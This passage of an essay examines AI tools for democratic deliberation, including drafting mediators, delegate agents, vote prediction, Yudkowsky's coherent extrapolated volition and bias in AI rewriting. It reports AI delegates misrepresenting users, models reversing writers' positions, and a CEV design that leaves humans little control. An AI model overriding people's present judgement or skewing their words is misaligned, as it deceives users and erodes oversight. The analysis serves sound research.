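A has the most first choices, but B wins by 9 points to 8 under the Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second. (The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, would choose A, because four of the seven prefer it to each of the others.) Counting first choices and using the Borda count are both defensible.

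How people express their preferences also affects the result. A secret ballot protects voters from pressure, and a public one makes them answerable for their choice. The same people may therefore vote differently under each, and neither vote is obviously a truer record of what they want.

Revel and Pénigaud conclude that tools can at best build "reasonable representations" of a collective will. Such a representation changes when people's views change, so it is not arbitrary, but it is an interpretation and can be wrong. It also depends on assumptions that users rarely see. A pollster assumes that a random sample can stand for everyone. Bridging methods rely on the assumption that a statement represents people if otherwise dissimilar groups support it. By that standard, a statement supported by 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans ranks above one supported by 80% and 10%, even though most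 people in both parties have not endorsed the first. The developers of drafting tools assume that a model can predict what each person would like and can summarise everyone's views faithfully.

The members of an assembly also become a group as they meet for months, form bonds and take joint responsibility for what they recommend. When a model combines the private texts of a drafting tool's users into a statement that begins "We believe", there is no such group to take responsibility for it.

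Revel and Pénigaud still see a use for drafting. They propose AI Reflectors, which would question people about their views and then summarise both the consensus and the disagreements that nobody can reconcile. They want people to use the summary as a guide to possible directions, not as a decision about which one to take. They oppose making it binding because voters could not see how the model had weighed their words, and because a model cannot take responsibility for its reasons as an official can. Their proposal depends on models being able to summarise thousands of opinions without distorting them, which they treat as an open question.

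This role is modest, but it suits value revision. Ruth can ask why she disagrees with a group statement if she reads it as one fallible summary, whereas taking it as society's verdict would give her a reason to conform.

### Formal decisions and informal talk

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) assess proposals to use language models to summarise debates, aggregate opinions and predict preferences. They think the democratic value of these uses is mixed at best. They argue that some parts of the democratic process are valuable in themselves, so a machine that produced the same result would not be a substitute. They also argue that societies need fair and transparent procedures to reconcile competing interests and values, and should not replace those procedures with something less transparent.

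Lazar and Manuali would therefore keep language models away from formal democratic decisions, but use them to strengthen the informal public sphere, where people seek information, form groups and hold leaders to account. Habermas makes a similar distinction in his two-track model. People first explore issues and find reasons in informal discussion, without pressure to decide. Parliaments, courts and agencies then turn public opinion into binding decisions that they must justify.

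The line is less clear in practice. A citizens' assembly makes recommendations without passing laws, but a government may have promised to act on them. An AI that drafts those recommendations works close to the formal track, even though it never votes.

### Which tools the objections reach

The objections apply very differently to the four kinds of tool:

| Objection | Drafting mediator | Opinion map | Reflection assistant | Assembly support |
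|---|---|---|---|---|
| People never answer one another | Yes, unless they also talk | Yes, unless they also meet | Only if no discussion follows | No |
| Agreement becomes the goal | Yes | Only in the consensus list | No | Only if AI drafts the recommendations |
| The design embeds a contested idea of democracy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conflict and its losers disappear | Yes, unless the statement records them | Less, because the map shows opposing groups | No | Only if AI drafts or softens what people say |

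The objection about embedded ideas applies to every tool, and to meetings that humans run, so it can't by itself be a reason to reject drafting. Organisers could correct the lack of exchange by adding a conversation. The objection to making agreement the goal applies most strongly to drafting, because the mediator's purpose is to choose the text that people will most readily accept.

How much that matters depends on whether the group needs a shared text. If an assembly has to publish one recommendation, somebody must draft it, and a machine may do that as well as a tired committee. People who are reconsidering what punishment is for have no deadline and don't have to sign anything. Ruth and Omar could disagree for years, and each might learn more from the other's objections than from a paragraph they could both accept.

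## The case for letting AI represent people or reason in their place

Ruth and Omar couldn't spend years debating every question their society faces. The Habermas Machine takes about an hour to cover three questions. Researchers took 67 policies from the 2022 programmes of Brazil's two main presidential candidates, and at that rate one person would need more than 22 hours to get through them. Faster software would save little of that time, because people would still have to read and write.

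Some people therefore think the middle path is too cautious. Voters already save time by choosing a candidate, but they have to accept all of that candidate's policies together. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, suggest that a personal AI agent could represent its user on each policy separately. A good model of a person might also reason further than the person has time to. A model of Ruth could read all the evidence on sentencing and work out which objections to her view of punishment she would accept.

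Representing Ruth is different from reasoning for her. An AI delegate that states her current views saves her time but doesn't revise her values. If it reasons its way to a new value, it speaks for a view she doesn't hold. Models can predict people's current views with moderate accuracy, but there is hardly any evidence that they can predict what people would conclude through their own reasoning.

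### AI delegates that deliberate for their users

On the public website Habermolt, AI agents deliberate while their users are away. According to *Habermolt*, which its developers published in May 2026, it works like this:

1. The agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views, which it takes into every deliberation.
2. At intervals that the user sets, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those for which it judges its notes to be good enough.
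3. It writes an opinion of two to four sentences on the user's behalf.
4. It reads the other agents' opinions, may propose a group statement, and ranks all the proposed statements.
5. The Schulze method picks a winner, which can change whenever an agent joins or a user edits something.
6. A weekly email shows the user one recent action, which another model has picked as the most likely to misrepresent them. The user can edit it, have the agent rewrite it, or withdraw it.

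Users can also send their agent to a particular deliberation, in which case it interviews them on that topic first.

By the time of the report, the site had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions. The opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone were more alike than those they wrote after a topic interview. Within a deliberation, the average similarity between two opinions was 0.745 without an interview and 0.649 with one, on a scale where 1 means the texts have the same vector. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions from notes alone began with "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive.

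The developers suspect that the model expresses its default view of a topic instead of the user's. The comparison isn't conclusive, because only 33 of the opinions followed a topic interview, and the users who did one may have had more unusual views to begin with.

The developers also compared the site's group statements with those from nine other methods, using two language models to judge which statement better fitted each user's notes and opinion. One judge preferred the site's statement to one that a single model had written from all the opinions in 62% of cases, and the other did so in 93%. But they rated the site's statements only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how readily a policymaker could act on them. No user judged any of these statements, and the difference between the two judges' preferences suggests that they are a poor substitute for users.

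### Standing in for an absent member

A more limited job is to fill in for someone who misses part of a discussion. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, ask what would make such a stand-in a good one. It needn't write exactly what the person would have written, since differences of style may not matter, but small differences of substance could add up over several rounds. They propose that the group should end up with an equally satisfactory result, and measure how far a stand-in falls short as

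$$\max_{\tau,\,Q}\; L\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[Q(\omega)\mid \pi^*,\tau\big],\; \mathbb{E}\big[Q(\omega)\mid \tilde\pi,\tau\big]\Big)$$

Here $\omega$ is the final group statement, $Q$ scores how much each member likes it, and $\tau$ is the mediator. The group behaves as $\pi^*$ when everyone is present and as $\tilde\pi$ when a model stands in for someone. $L$ measures the gap between the two expected results. Taking the maximum means a stand-in has to work with every mediator and scoring method under consideration.

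Jarrett and colleagues trained and tested models on 1,662 discussions from the Habermas Machine research. People still wrote their own opinions, and the model wrote only the critique of the first draft. In a discussion of a wealth tax, one participant accepted some compulsory tax but warned that rich people would leave if it was too severe. The critique from the larger of the two trained models also agreed with the draft and warned against driving people out of the country. But the participant had already made this point in their opinion, which the model was given, so the model needed only to repeat it.

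When models trained to stand in for participants wrote one or all of the critiques, the final statement scored about as well as it had with the real critiques. Untrained models lowered the score. A reward model, not the participants, gave these scores. The test was also easy to pass when only one person was replaced, because the mediator tended to ignore unusual critiques. A poor stand-in for a lone abolitionist could score well because the mediator might have ignored the real abolitionist too. Jarrett and colleagues call for validation by real people, and intend their models for testing decision procedures, not for replacing anyone's accountability.

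### Predicting votes

Gudiño and colleagues tried something closer to a personal voting agent. They used 8,719 choices that 267 people had made between pairs of the Brazilian policies, training six language models on the choices of half the participants and testing them on those of the other half. The best model predicted 77% of choices correctly and the next best 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models tended to do better than assuming that people always prefer the policies of the candidate on their own side of politics.

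The models received a description of each test participant, including their age, education, location and politics, but none of their choices. Two people with the same description would get the same predicted vote, so these agents are closer to demographic averages than to models of individuals. In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) gave a newer model much more information about 90 people, using transcripts of interviews in which they discussed the minimum wage and hiring foreign workers. The model predicted their positions on two policies in these areas with 82% accuracy.

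Mistakes about individuals matter less if they cancel out in the total. When Gudiño and colleagues added predicted choices to a small random sample, they got a better estimate of what all 267 participants wanted than the sample alone gave. But all six models were less accurate for conservatives than for liberals, and for people without a college education than for those with one. Errors like these don't cancel. If 500 liberals all want one policy and 500 conservatives all want another, a model that is right about 80% of the liberals and 70% of the conservatives would predict 550 votes for the liberals' policy, 400 from liberals and 150 from conservatives, which turns a tie into a 55–45 win.

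### Deliberations inside a model

In a simulated deliberation, a language model plays every participant. A designer describes the participants, perhaps from census data or old survey answers. They state their opinions, argue for several rounds, and then state their opinions again. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero built agents from the records of Swiss lawmakers and had agents from the same party deliberate, to see whether their joint statements would cover more of the party's internal views than its official communications do.

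Simulations are cheap and anyone can rerun them with different assumptions. A society could use one to look for objections before a real assembly meets. To show what real people would conclude, though, simulated participants would have to influence one another as people do. Researchers often describe such influence with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which a person's next opinion is a mixture of the group's current opinions and their own starting point:

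$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t) + (1-\lambda_i)\,x_i(0)$$

The weights $w_{ij}$ add up to 1, and $\lambda_i$ is the person's susceptibility to the group. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) fitted models of this kind to 20 rounds of discussion between AI agents and found average susceptibilities above 0.8. Suppose a simulated Ruth starts at 6 on a seven-point scale of support for long sentences and gives all the weight to other members, who average 3. With a susceptibility of 0.8, she would drop to 3.6 after one round ($0.8 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 6$). The real participants in the chatbot experiment moved by less than a point on average, though many of them faced less disagreement.

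In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, nobody can end up outside the range of the group's starting opinions. But according to *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026), agents from some model families do leave that range, because something other than their starting opinion pulls on them. This could be useful when a question has a known answer and the agents move towards it. On a question like the purpose of punishment, the simulated public would have moved towards the model's own view, which none of the people it was playing held.

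### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004) described an extreme form of reasoning on people's behalf in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He proposed that a future superintelligent AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together.

His simplest example is a man called Fred who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so someone who wants to help Fred has a reason to give him that one. Yudkowsky would extend this to moral questions:

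1. The AI models what each person would want with more knowledge, more time to think, and the character they wish they had.
2. It models how people would influence one another as they developed, since nobody forms values alone.
3. It looks for wishes that many of these improved people share strongly and few oppose.
4. It acts on those, and leaves options open where it can't predict what people would want.

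Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. If Ruth wants long sentences only because she overestimates how many released prisoners reoffend, the distance is short, because she would change her mind as soon as she saw the figures. If she would give up the idea that criminals deserve to suffer only after years of study and argument, the distance is longer. It is longest for conclusions she would find incomprehensible.

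Like Williams, Yudkowsky expects some practice that now seems normal to look as bad as slavery one day. He also argues against leaving each step to people's present judgement, because a society that accepts only changes it can already approve of could block its own moral progress. He thinks most American abolitionists of 1800, for example, would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and might have doubted abolition itself if they had known it would lead there.

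Yudkowsky would not, however, allow this kind of reasoning between humans. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his answer should stand, because people are bad at working out what others would want and too ready to interfere. Yudkowsky makes an exception for AI because he assumes it could work out what people would want far more reliably. He also says that humanity would stay in charge, because the system would replace itself or shut down if people's extrapolated wishes were against it. But those wishes would be predicted, and the only control left to living people might be a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers yes or no. Yudkowsky was unsure whether even that would be necessary.

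Yudkowsky declared parts of the essay obsolete almost immediately. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two main problems: the process would be extremely difficult to build, and human values may not converge. The design partly addresses the second problem because the AI would act only where people's wishes agreed, but that might leave it with very little to do.

### Predicting a changed mind

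All of these proposals need accurate models of people. To reason in people's place, a model must also predict what they would think after discussion, and a high score on their present views is no evidence that it can. The 82% in Ravi and colleagues' study, for example, measures accuracy against positions that people gave before their interviews. A model might correctly predict that Ruth believes in retribution but not whether Omar's question about the reformed murderer would shake that belief.

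To test this, researchers would need people's views before and after a real deliberation, along with the material they read. They would give a model everything except the later views and ask it to predict them. Simple accuracy would be misleading, because many people don't move. In the Habermas Machine experiments, for example, a model that always predicted no change would have been right more often than not. A fairer score compares the two. If $b_i$ is person $i$'s rating before the deliberation, $a_i$ the rating afterwards and $\hat a_i$ the model's prediction, the score is

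$$1 - \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \hat a_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2}$$

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than assuming nobody's views will change scores 0. The model should also have to beat a forecast that shifts everyone's views by the same amount. Otherwise, it could pass just by predicting that support for the Japanese pension plan tends to fall, without predicting whose support would fall.

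Deliberative Polls and the Habermas Machine experiments have already produced suitable data. The closest study is *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), which built agents from real respondents in South Korea's 2017 Shin-Kori deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. The agents reproduced neither the panel's initial opinions nor how those opinions changed between surveys. In other tests with six language models, simulated Koreans exchanged arguments and often changed position, but their opinions varied too little and did not reliably reflect differences between demographic groups. The researchers suggest using such simulations to raise arguments and perspectives rather than to reproduce a real public.

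This is strong evidence against relying on simulated publics today, but it doesn't show that prediction is impossible. The agents started from the wrong opinions, which made the later changes harder to match. A cleaner test would give the model each person's first answer, but no known study has run that test on individuals and found that a model passes. Even a pass would only show that the model can predict the effects of a weekend or so of discussion. Nobody could check a prediction of what Ruth would think after a thousand years of reflection, because no one can reflect for that long.

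### Reporting back

Defenders of delegates can reply that a delegate doesn't have to be right the first time, because it can report back to its user. Ruth's agent might read hundreds of opinions on prisons and tell her that one objection, Omar's, seems likely to change her mind. She could then think it over and decide for herself. This would save her most of the reading, and any change in her values would be a response to reasons she had weighed. This is the best version of the proposal, though it makes the agent more like a reflection assistant than a representative.

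Habermolt lets users revise the opinions their agents submit, but few do. Of the 91 people whose site-hosted agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. Some of the other 83 may have been satisfied, but the figures don't show how many had checked. The platform could estimate the share of opinions that misrepresent people by asking each user to check one of their agent's opinions, chosen at random. If all 91 replied, the estimate would be accurate to within about ten percentage points.

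The few corrections suggest what the others may be missing. Users softened claims that their agents had overstated, for example by calling AI "supporting" rather than "essential" infrastructure. The agents may have overstated these claims partly because their instructions forbid hedging. One user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded the point in its rewrite but still argued for a world government, and the user gave up.

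A correction also doesn't carry over to similar opinions that the agent has already submitted elsewhere, so the more active an agent has been, the more work its user has to do. *Habermolt* also acknowledges that the platform can't tell whether a user is correcting a mistake or has changed their mind, a gap that matters more for value revision. The paper leaves open whether delegated deliberation changes the people it represents.

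If hardly anyone checks on their delegate, people still decide whether to have one and what to tell it in the interview, and they keep a veto they seldom use. Defenders could point out that most citizens don't check on their elected representatives either. But a politician has to defend decisions in public and can lose an election, whereas Ruth may be the only person who can notice that her agent is wrong about her. If a conversation with Omar changes her mind about punishment and she forgets to update the agent's notes, the agent will keep ranking statements by her old values.

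## Whether people revise their values or only accept a text

Someone who hopes that AI-assisted deliberation can revise values would predict that Ruth will stop believing that criminals deserve to suffer, still hold the new view months later, and apply it to questions she never discussed, such as how a school should punish bullies. A more modest prediction, closer to what the Habermas Machine's developers claim, is that she will change her mind about how many people should be in prison but not about what punishment is for. Critics of machine drafting expect her to give a well-written group statement a high score but keep her original opinions.

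To find out whether people revise their values or only accept a text, researchers have to measure values, policy opinions and endorsement of the text separately, and repeat the measurements later. Deliberation without AI is the baseline.

### What people do without AI

Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion is the best-known case of ordinary people deliberating on a moral question. It recommended changing the country's constitutional ban, and voters removed the ban in a 2018 referendum. In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) mention it as one of a growing number of assemblies whose recommendations have become prominent in public debate.

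The recommendation doesn't show whether the members revised their values. Some may have still believed that abortion is wrong but voted for change because they had concluded the ban did little to prevent it. The referendum result is just as ambiguous, since Irish values may have been changing long before the assembly met.

The Deliberative Poll America in One Room provides better evidence because the researchers followed up with the participants. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that a random sample of 523 registered voters spent a long weekend in Dallas in September 2019 discussing the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy. A control group of 844 stayed at home and answered essentially the same questions.

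Republicans and Democrats began strongly polarised on 26 of the 47 proposals. By Sunday, their average positions had moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26. Republicans shifted by as much as 40 percentage points on the most hardline immigration proposals, as did Democrats on the most ambitious redistribution plans. The control group hardly changed.

The researchers averaged each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). By July 2020, ten months later, participants had moved considerably back towards their original scores. When they were compared with the control group, the long-term effect on their policy views seemed to disappear.

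Fishkin and colleagues argue that the loss of many new opinions doesn't matter for public consultation, where the aim is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh. They accept that it is a problem for anyone who wants a more deliberative society. It is also a problem for value revision. A value supports many opinions, so if participants had revised their values over the weekend, more of the new opinions should have survived. This evidence is indirect, because the score covers only opinions about policies, and participants had gone home to a bitter election campaign that may have given them new reasons to change their minds again.

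However, participants still differed from the control group shortly before the 2020 election. Biden led Trump by 28.2 points among participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to the political engagement that the weekend stimulated. Some of it could also reflect differences between people willing to spend a weekend in Dallas and people who only fill in questionnaires. If Fishkin and colleagues are right, deliberation had a more lasting effect on how people approach politics than on their conclusions. That would fit DemocracyNext's hope that assemblies build skills, but it would not be a change in values.

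### Whether opinions follow from reasons

A group can also change its opinions without reasoning any better. Niemeyer and colleagues therefore use the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures how well people's policy choices fit their reasons. Before and after a forum, participants rank a few policies and rate 20 to 40 statements about the issue. These "considerations" include values as well as factual beliefs. The index is high if pairs of participants agree on the policies roughly as much as they agree on the considerations.

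Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives the formula as

$$\text{DRI} = 1 - \frac{2}{n_p}\sum_{(i,j)} \big|\rho(C_i, C_j) - \rho(P_i, P_j)\big|$$

Here $C_i$ is person $i$'s ratings of the considerations, $P_i$ is their ranking of the policies, and $n_p$ is the number of pairs of people. Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho$, is 1 if two people put everything in the same order and −1 if their orders are exactly reversed. A group whose policy rankings fit its considerations perfectly scores 1, and random answers give a score near 0.

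Suppose Ruth, Omar and Grace discuss prisons. Grace's views on punishment are close to Ruth's, but at first she follows her party's line and ranks the policies almost as Omar does. During the discussion she notices that her ranking doesn't match her views, and she changes the ranking. The table compares this outcome with one in which all three simply adopt the same ranking.

| Pair | Considerations | Policies before | Policies after Grace reconsiders | Policies if all adopt one ranking |
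|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth and Omar | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1 |
| Ruth and Grace | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Omar and Grace | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 |
| **Group's index** | | **−0.07** | **1** | **−0.33** |

The first score is $1 - \tfrac{2}{3}(0 + 1.2 + 0.4) \approx -0.07$. When Grace reconsiders, the index rises to 1, even though Ruth and Omar disagree as much as before. When everyone accepts the same ranking for no shared reason, it falls to −0.33. Unlike an endorsement rating, the index can therefore detect some cases in which people have only accepted a text.

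But nobody in the example revised a value, even when the index reached its maximum. Grace only brought her policy choices into line with what she already believed. Niemeyer and colleagues describe a real case of this kind, a citizens' jury on a rough road through the Daintree rainforest in Australia. The jurors could recommend anything from surfacing the road to closing it. Their index rose from −0.07 to 0.49. Niemeyer and colleagues argue that the jurors had agreed on many considerations from the start, but misleading claims from environmentalists and developers had split them into camps, and deliberation ended that split.

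A high score also doesn't mean a group's values are good. Slave owners whose policies followed from their shared beliefs about slaves could score 1. The surveys behind the index are more useful here than the index, because they record each person's considerations before and after deliberation. Researchers could separate the statements about values from those about facts and check which ones people changed their views on.

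#### Results from 19 forums

Niemeyer and colleagues applied the index to 19 forums in Western countries, and it rose in 16 of them. Taking part in a forum raised the index by an average of 0.113, and most scores are between 0 and 1. In a Swedish study, the scores of a control group that only filled in the surveys did not improve.

Group building at the start of a forum made the biggest difference. Niemeyer and colleagues graded it on five levels, and each additional level was associated with a rise of 0.076. At the fourth level participants write their own principles for the discussion, and at the fifth they also receive mindfulness training. Groups did less well on complex topics, but the effect was much smaller when the group building was good. Longer forums did no better than short ones.

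These results are less impressive because only 387 of the 722 participants are in the analysis, and those who completed the surveys may have been the most committed. The index can also rise because people leave. In one forum on climate change, the most sceptical participants left once they realised that their views would not prevail, and the group's score then improved. An agonist would see this as a good example of a procedure that hides the people whose views lost.

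If group building matters this much, the Habermas Machine may leave out an important cause of good reasoning, since its participants never meet. Researchers could test this by giving the surveys to groups that use the machine, having only some of the groups meet first.

The self-reflection experiment measured the quality of discussion, but Flechtner's results suggest that this is a poor substitute for measuring how well people connect the policies they favor to their values. In 1,980 simulated discussions, groups of five AI agents did about as well as people on measures such as respect and justification. But their gains on the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures that connection, were small and came mostly on tractable questions, not on ethically contested ones. The agents also started with about a third of the diversity of views in human assemblies. People who talk with a chatbot before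 meeting one another are in a very different position from five copies of a model, but they too could argue more politely and fully without connecting policies to values any better.

### Asking people which values are wiser

Moral graph elicitation deals with values more directly than any of the earlier tools. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, designed it as a way to decide how AI models should behave. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might check that it is open and quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the quietness criterion reflects a value, because it concerns what the person cares about in friendship.

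The process works like this:

1. A participant picks a question that someone might ask a chatbot. One comes from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, another from a parent whose son won't do his homework.
2. An interviewer built on GPT-4 asks what a chatbot should consider in its reply. If the participant offers a slogan or a rule, it asks what good the rule is meant to protect, when they have lived by it, or whom they admire for doing so.
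3. The interviewer turns the answers into a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to when making such a choice. The participant edits the card until it seems right.
4. GPT-4 writes stories in which an invented person moves from one participant's value to another's. Each participant reads three and says whether the person became wiser.
5. If a majority says yes, the software draws an arrow from the first value to the second. The values and arrows together are the moral graph.

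A new value is "wiser" than an old one in a given situation if a person who has learned to choose by the new value no longer needs the old one, because the new value makes clear what mattered about the old one or balances it with something else. Ruth might tell the interviewer that criminals should suffer, and then realise, when it asks about a case she remembers, that she was paying attention to whether anyone had acknowledged what the victim lost. If she came to think that a sentence could acknowledge that loss without making the criminal suffer, she would have found a wiser value.

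The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, the algorithm that Google's founders devised to rank web pages. Under this method, if some people judge B wiser than A, and others judge C wiser than B, C gains support over A even if nobody compared the two. A value that few people hold at first can therefore rise in the ranking. A call for abolition would have scored badly on a consensus list, but it might have risen in a moral graph if most readers of the stories thought that people who moved towards it had become wiser.

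#### The trial with 500 Americans

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the process on 500 people who matched the US population on age, sex and politics. It took a median of 15 minutes and produced 85 values and 100 arrows. Nearly everyone (97%) ended up with a values card, including people who had started with a slogan like "Abortion is murder". About 89% felt well represented. In follow-up questions, 70.3% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for the other participants.

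The researchers also showed participants their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% thought theirs was placed fairly. This is the study's closest result to value revision, because someone who accepts that another value is wiser than their own has a reason to adopt it. But the researchers did not find out whether anyone did. Participants also said they had a better idea of what was important to them afterwards, which may only mean that the interview had helped them describe values they already held.

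The choice of question also made agreement easier. Participants said how a chatbot should advise the girl, not whether abortion is wrong. Two people who disagree about abortion could both want the chatbot to help her find someone with more life experience to talk to. Klingefjord and colleagues think many conflicts of value are illusory in this way, and that a slogan often hides a value the other side could accept. They may be right, but the card leaves out the moral belief of someone who thinks abortion kills a child.

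They cite a value called "Informed Autonomy" as evidence that the graph finds expertise. It rose in the PageRank ranking as more people's judgements came in, and it was the most common value among participants who had had or considered an abortion. This evidence is thin, because the value appeared in only 22% of the 60 conversations with those participants, or about 13.

The larger weakness is in the stories about moving from one value to another. GPT-4 proposed these transitions and was instructed to make them seem like plausible gains in wisdom. The graph contained only one small cycle (a loop in which each value is supposedly wiser than the last), which seems to show that people share a sense of moral progress. But it could also show that GPT-4 ranks values consistently and writes a good story for each step. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people,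 and suggest using real people's accounts instead. Researchers could check by writing a story in each direction for every pair of values. If readers thought the person had become wiser either way, the graph's arrows would be weak evidence about values.

In 2024 the same team was building a larger graph and preparing to train a model on it. To study value revision, it would be more useful to interview the original participants again a few months later, without showing them their old cards, and see whether their values had changed in the direction of the graph's arrows.

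### Following a change of mind as it happens

Surveys show that people changed but not why. For *An AI-Powered Framework for Analyzing Collective Idea Evolution in Deliberative Assemblies*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2025) organised a three-day assembly of 19 MIT students on making the university more sustainable. They recorded over 40 hours of conversation through personal microphones, then used language models to search the transcripts for the causes of change. The AI did not help mediate the discussion.

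In one analysis, researchers used a model to find 488 suggestions, while the students passed 16 recommendations. They examined the 100 suggestions furthest in meaning from any recommendation and judged that 13 were distinct, practical ideas the assembly had overlooked. Most of the other 87 overlapped with recommendations or expressed priorities instead of policies. A list like this would help participants trace what happened to their ideas.

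The other analysis followed individual students. For each proposal, a model collected, in order, everything a student had said that revealed their view. One student had supported selling MIT's investments in fossil fuels, partly so that the university would lead by example. On the last day, an expert told the student that these investments were a tiny part of the endowment, so selling them would be difficult and would not hurt the companies. The student said this had "flipped my perspective" and moved from "agree" to "neutral".

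Six others withdrew their support, and the proposal fell below the 80% it needed. Three of the six said that their opinion had changed. The other three said that the question put to the assembly had affected how they voted, which suggests that they were voting strategically. The final tally would count all seven losses of support the same way, regardless of the reason.

According to Poole-Dayan and colleagues, the first student still strongly valued divestment in principle. The student had changed their opinion in response to reasons but kept the value behind it. Anyone who read only the final recommendations might wrongly conclude that the students had rejected divestment altogether.

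The method can follow only what people say aloud, and it depends on recognising when they express a value, which people find hard. For a bachelor's thesis, *Extracting Value, Value Tension, and Points of Agreement From Deliberation*, Singh (2026) had two people mark the values, conflicts of value and points of agreement in five parliamentary debates. Both marked the same 18 items, but one marked a further 14 and the other a further 20. When people disagree this much about which values are in a transcript, a small change between the first day and the last could easily be a measurement error. A tracing tool should therefore show its evidence to the person whose values it traces and let them correct it.

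### What a decisive study would record

The experiments with AI-assisted groups have mostly measured policy opinions over short periods. Participants' positions in the Habermas Machine experiments shifted modestly towards agreement, and the self-reflection chatbot affected when people changed their positions more than how far they moved. Neither study reports following up with participants months later. The moral graph trial asked participants about their values, but only once. The study that found a chatbot's effect on moral judgements lasted 14 days did survey participants again, but it tested persuasion, not group deliberation.

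The closest research into later effects on groups is about voting. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues ask in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* whether people who take part in automated deliberation become more deliberative voters. But a vote, like a policy score, can change while the values behind it stay the same.

A study that could settle the matter would randomly assign people to discuss a moral question with an AI mediator, to discuss it with a human one, or only to read one another's opinions. Before the discussion, straight after it, three months later and a year later, it would record:

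- their values, using questions that fix the facts, such as "If long sentences did nothing to prevent crime, should a murderer still serve 30 years?"
- their answers on a subject nobody discussed but to which the same value applies
- their policy opinions
- their reasons in their own words, and whether they would reconsider if a reason turned out to be false.

The study would record endorsement of the group statement separately. If Ruth had revised her value, her answers about the murderer and the school bullies would both change, and the changes would last at least a year. If she had only changed her opinion, her view on prison numbers would change but her other answers would not. If she had only accepted a text, her endorsement would be high but none of her answers would change.

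The study would have to be fairly large. Suppose that a year later 10% of people in the AI-mediated groups had revised a value, compared with 5% in the human-mediated groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% threshold, the number of people needed in each condition is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.95)}{(0.10 - 0.05)^2} \approx 430$$

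People in the same group influence one another, so they provide less information than the same number of separate individuals. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.1 between members' answers, the number of participants needed in each condition rises to about 600. If 30% dropped out over the year, the researchers would have to start with about 860 in each condition, or 2,600 in all. The Habermas Machine experiments recruited more than twice that total.

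## Whether the AI tilts the result

Even if such a study found that Ruth had revised her value and still held the new one a year later, a slant in the AI might have caused the change. A mediator that leaned slightly towards leniency in every group would produce many people like Ruth, and most of them could give sincere reasons for their new view.

An AI has a directional bias if it consistently shifts people's words towards one side of an issue when it rewrites or summarises them. The Habermas Machine's developers found no significant effect of such a bias on participants, but their test could not rule out a moderate one. Other researchers have measured bias more directly, though mostly outside deliberation. Bias can enter when AI helps people write, summarises what they wrote, or joins the discussion.

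### When AI rewrites an opinion

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models short texts people had written on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control, feminism and the death penalty. Some texts were Twitter posts to improve, and others were one-sentence arguments to turn into posts. The researchers told every model to keep the writer's voice and meaning.

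The researchers used five classifiers to score each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), before and after. Each classifier is a program that compares a text's vector with the average vectors of texts that people had labelled as for or against. The bias on a topic is the average change in score across a balanced sample of supporters and opponents. A model that made both sides sound more extreme by the same amount would therefore show roughly no bias.

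All the models showed directional biases, which were mostly similar. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, moved the Twitter posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. Those topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so part of the bias may be towards approving language rather than towards the left or right.

The models also tended to shift texts towards the opinions they gave when asked for a statement on the topic ($r = 0.41$), but this correlation accounts for only about a sixth of the variation. On atheism, the models expressed a favourable opinion but edited people's posts in the other direction. Asking a model for its opinions is therefore a poor way to predict how it will edit.

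Some rewrites reversed the writer's position. One person had sarcastically called ice cracking in summer "SO ALARMING" and added a tag calling climate change a hoax. The rewrite made the alarm sincere and ended with a tag calling for climate action. The main analysis leaves out such reversals because few users would publish them, but they were common on some topics, and the rate varied widely between models. Gemma 3 12B reversed 61% of posts against feminism, compared with 19% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

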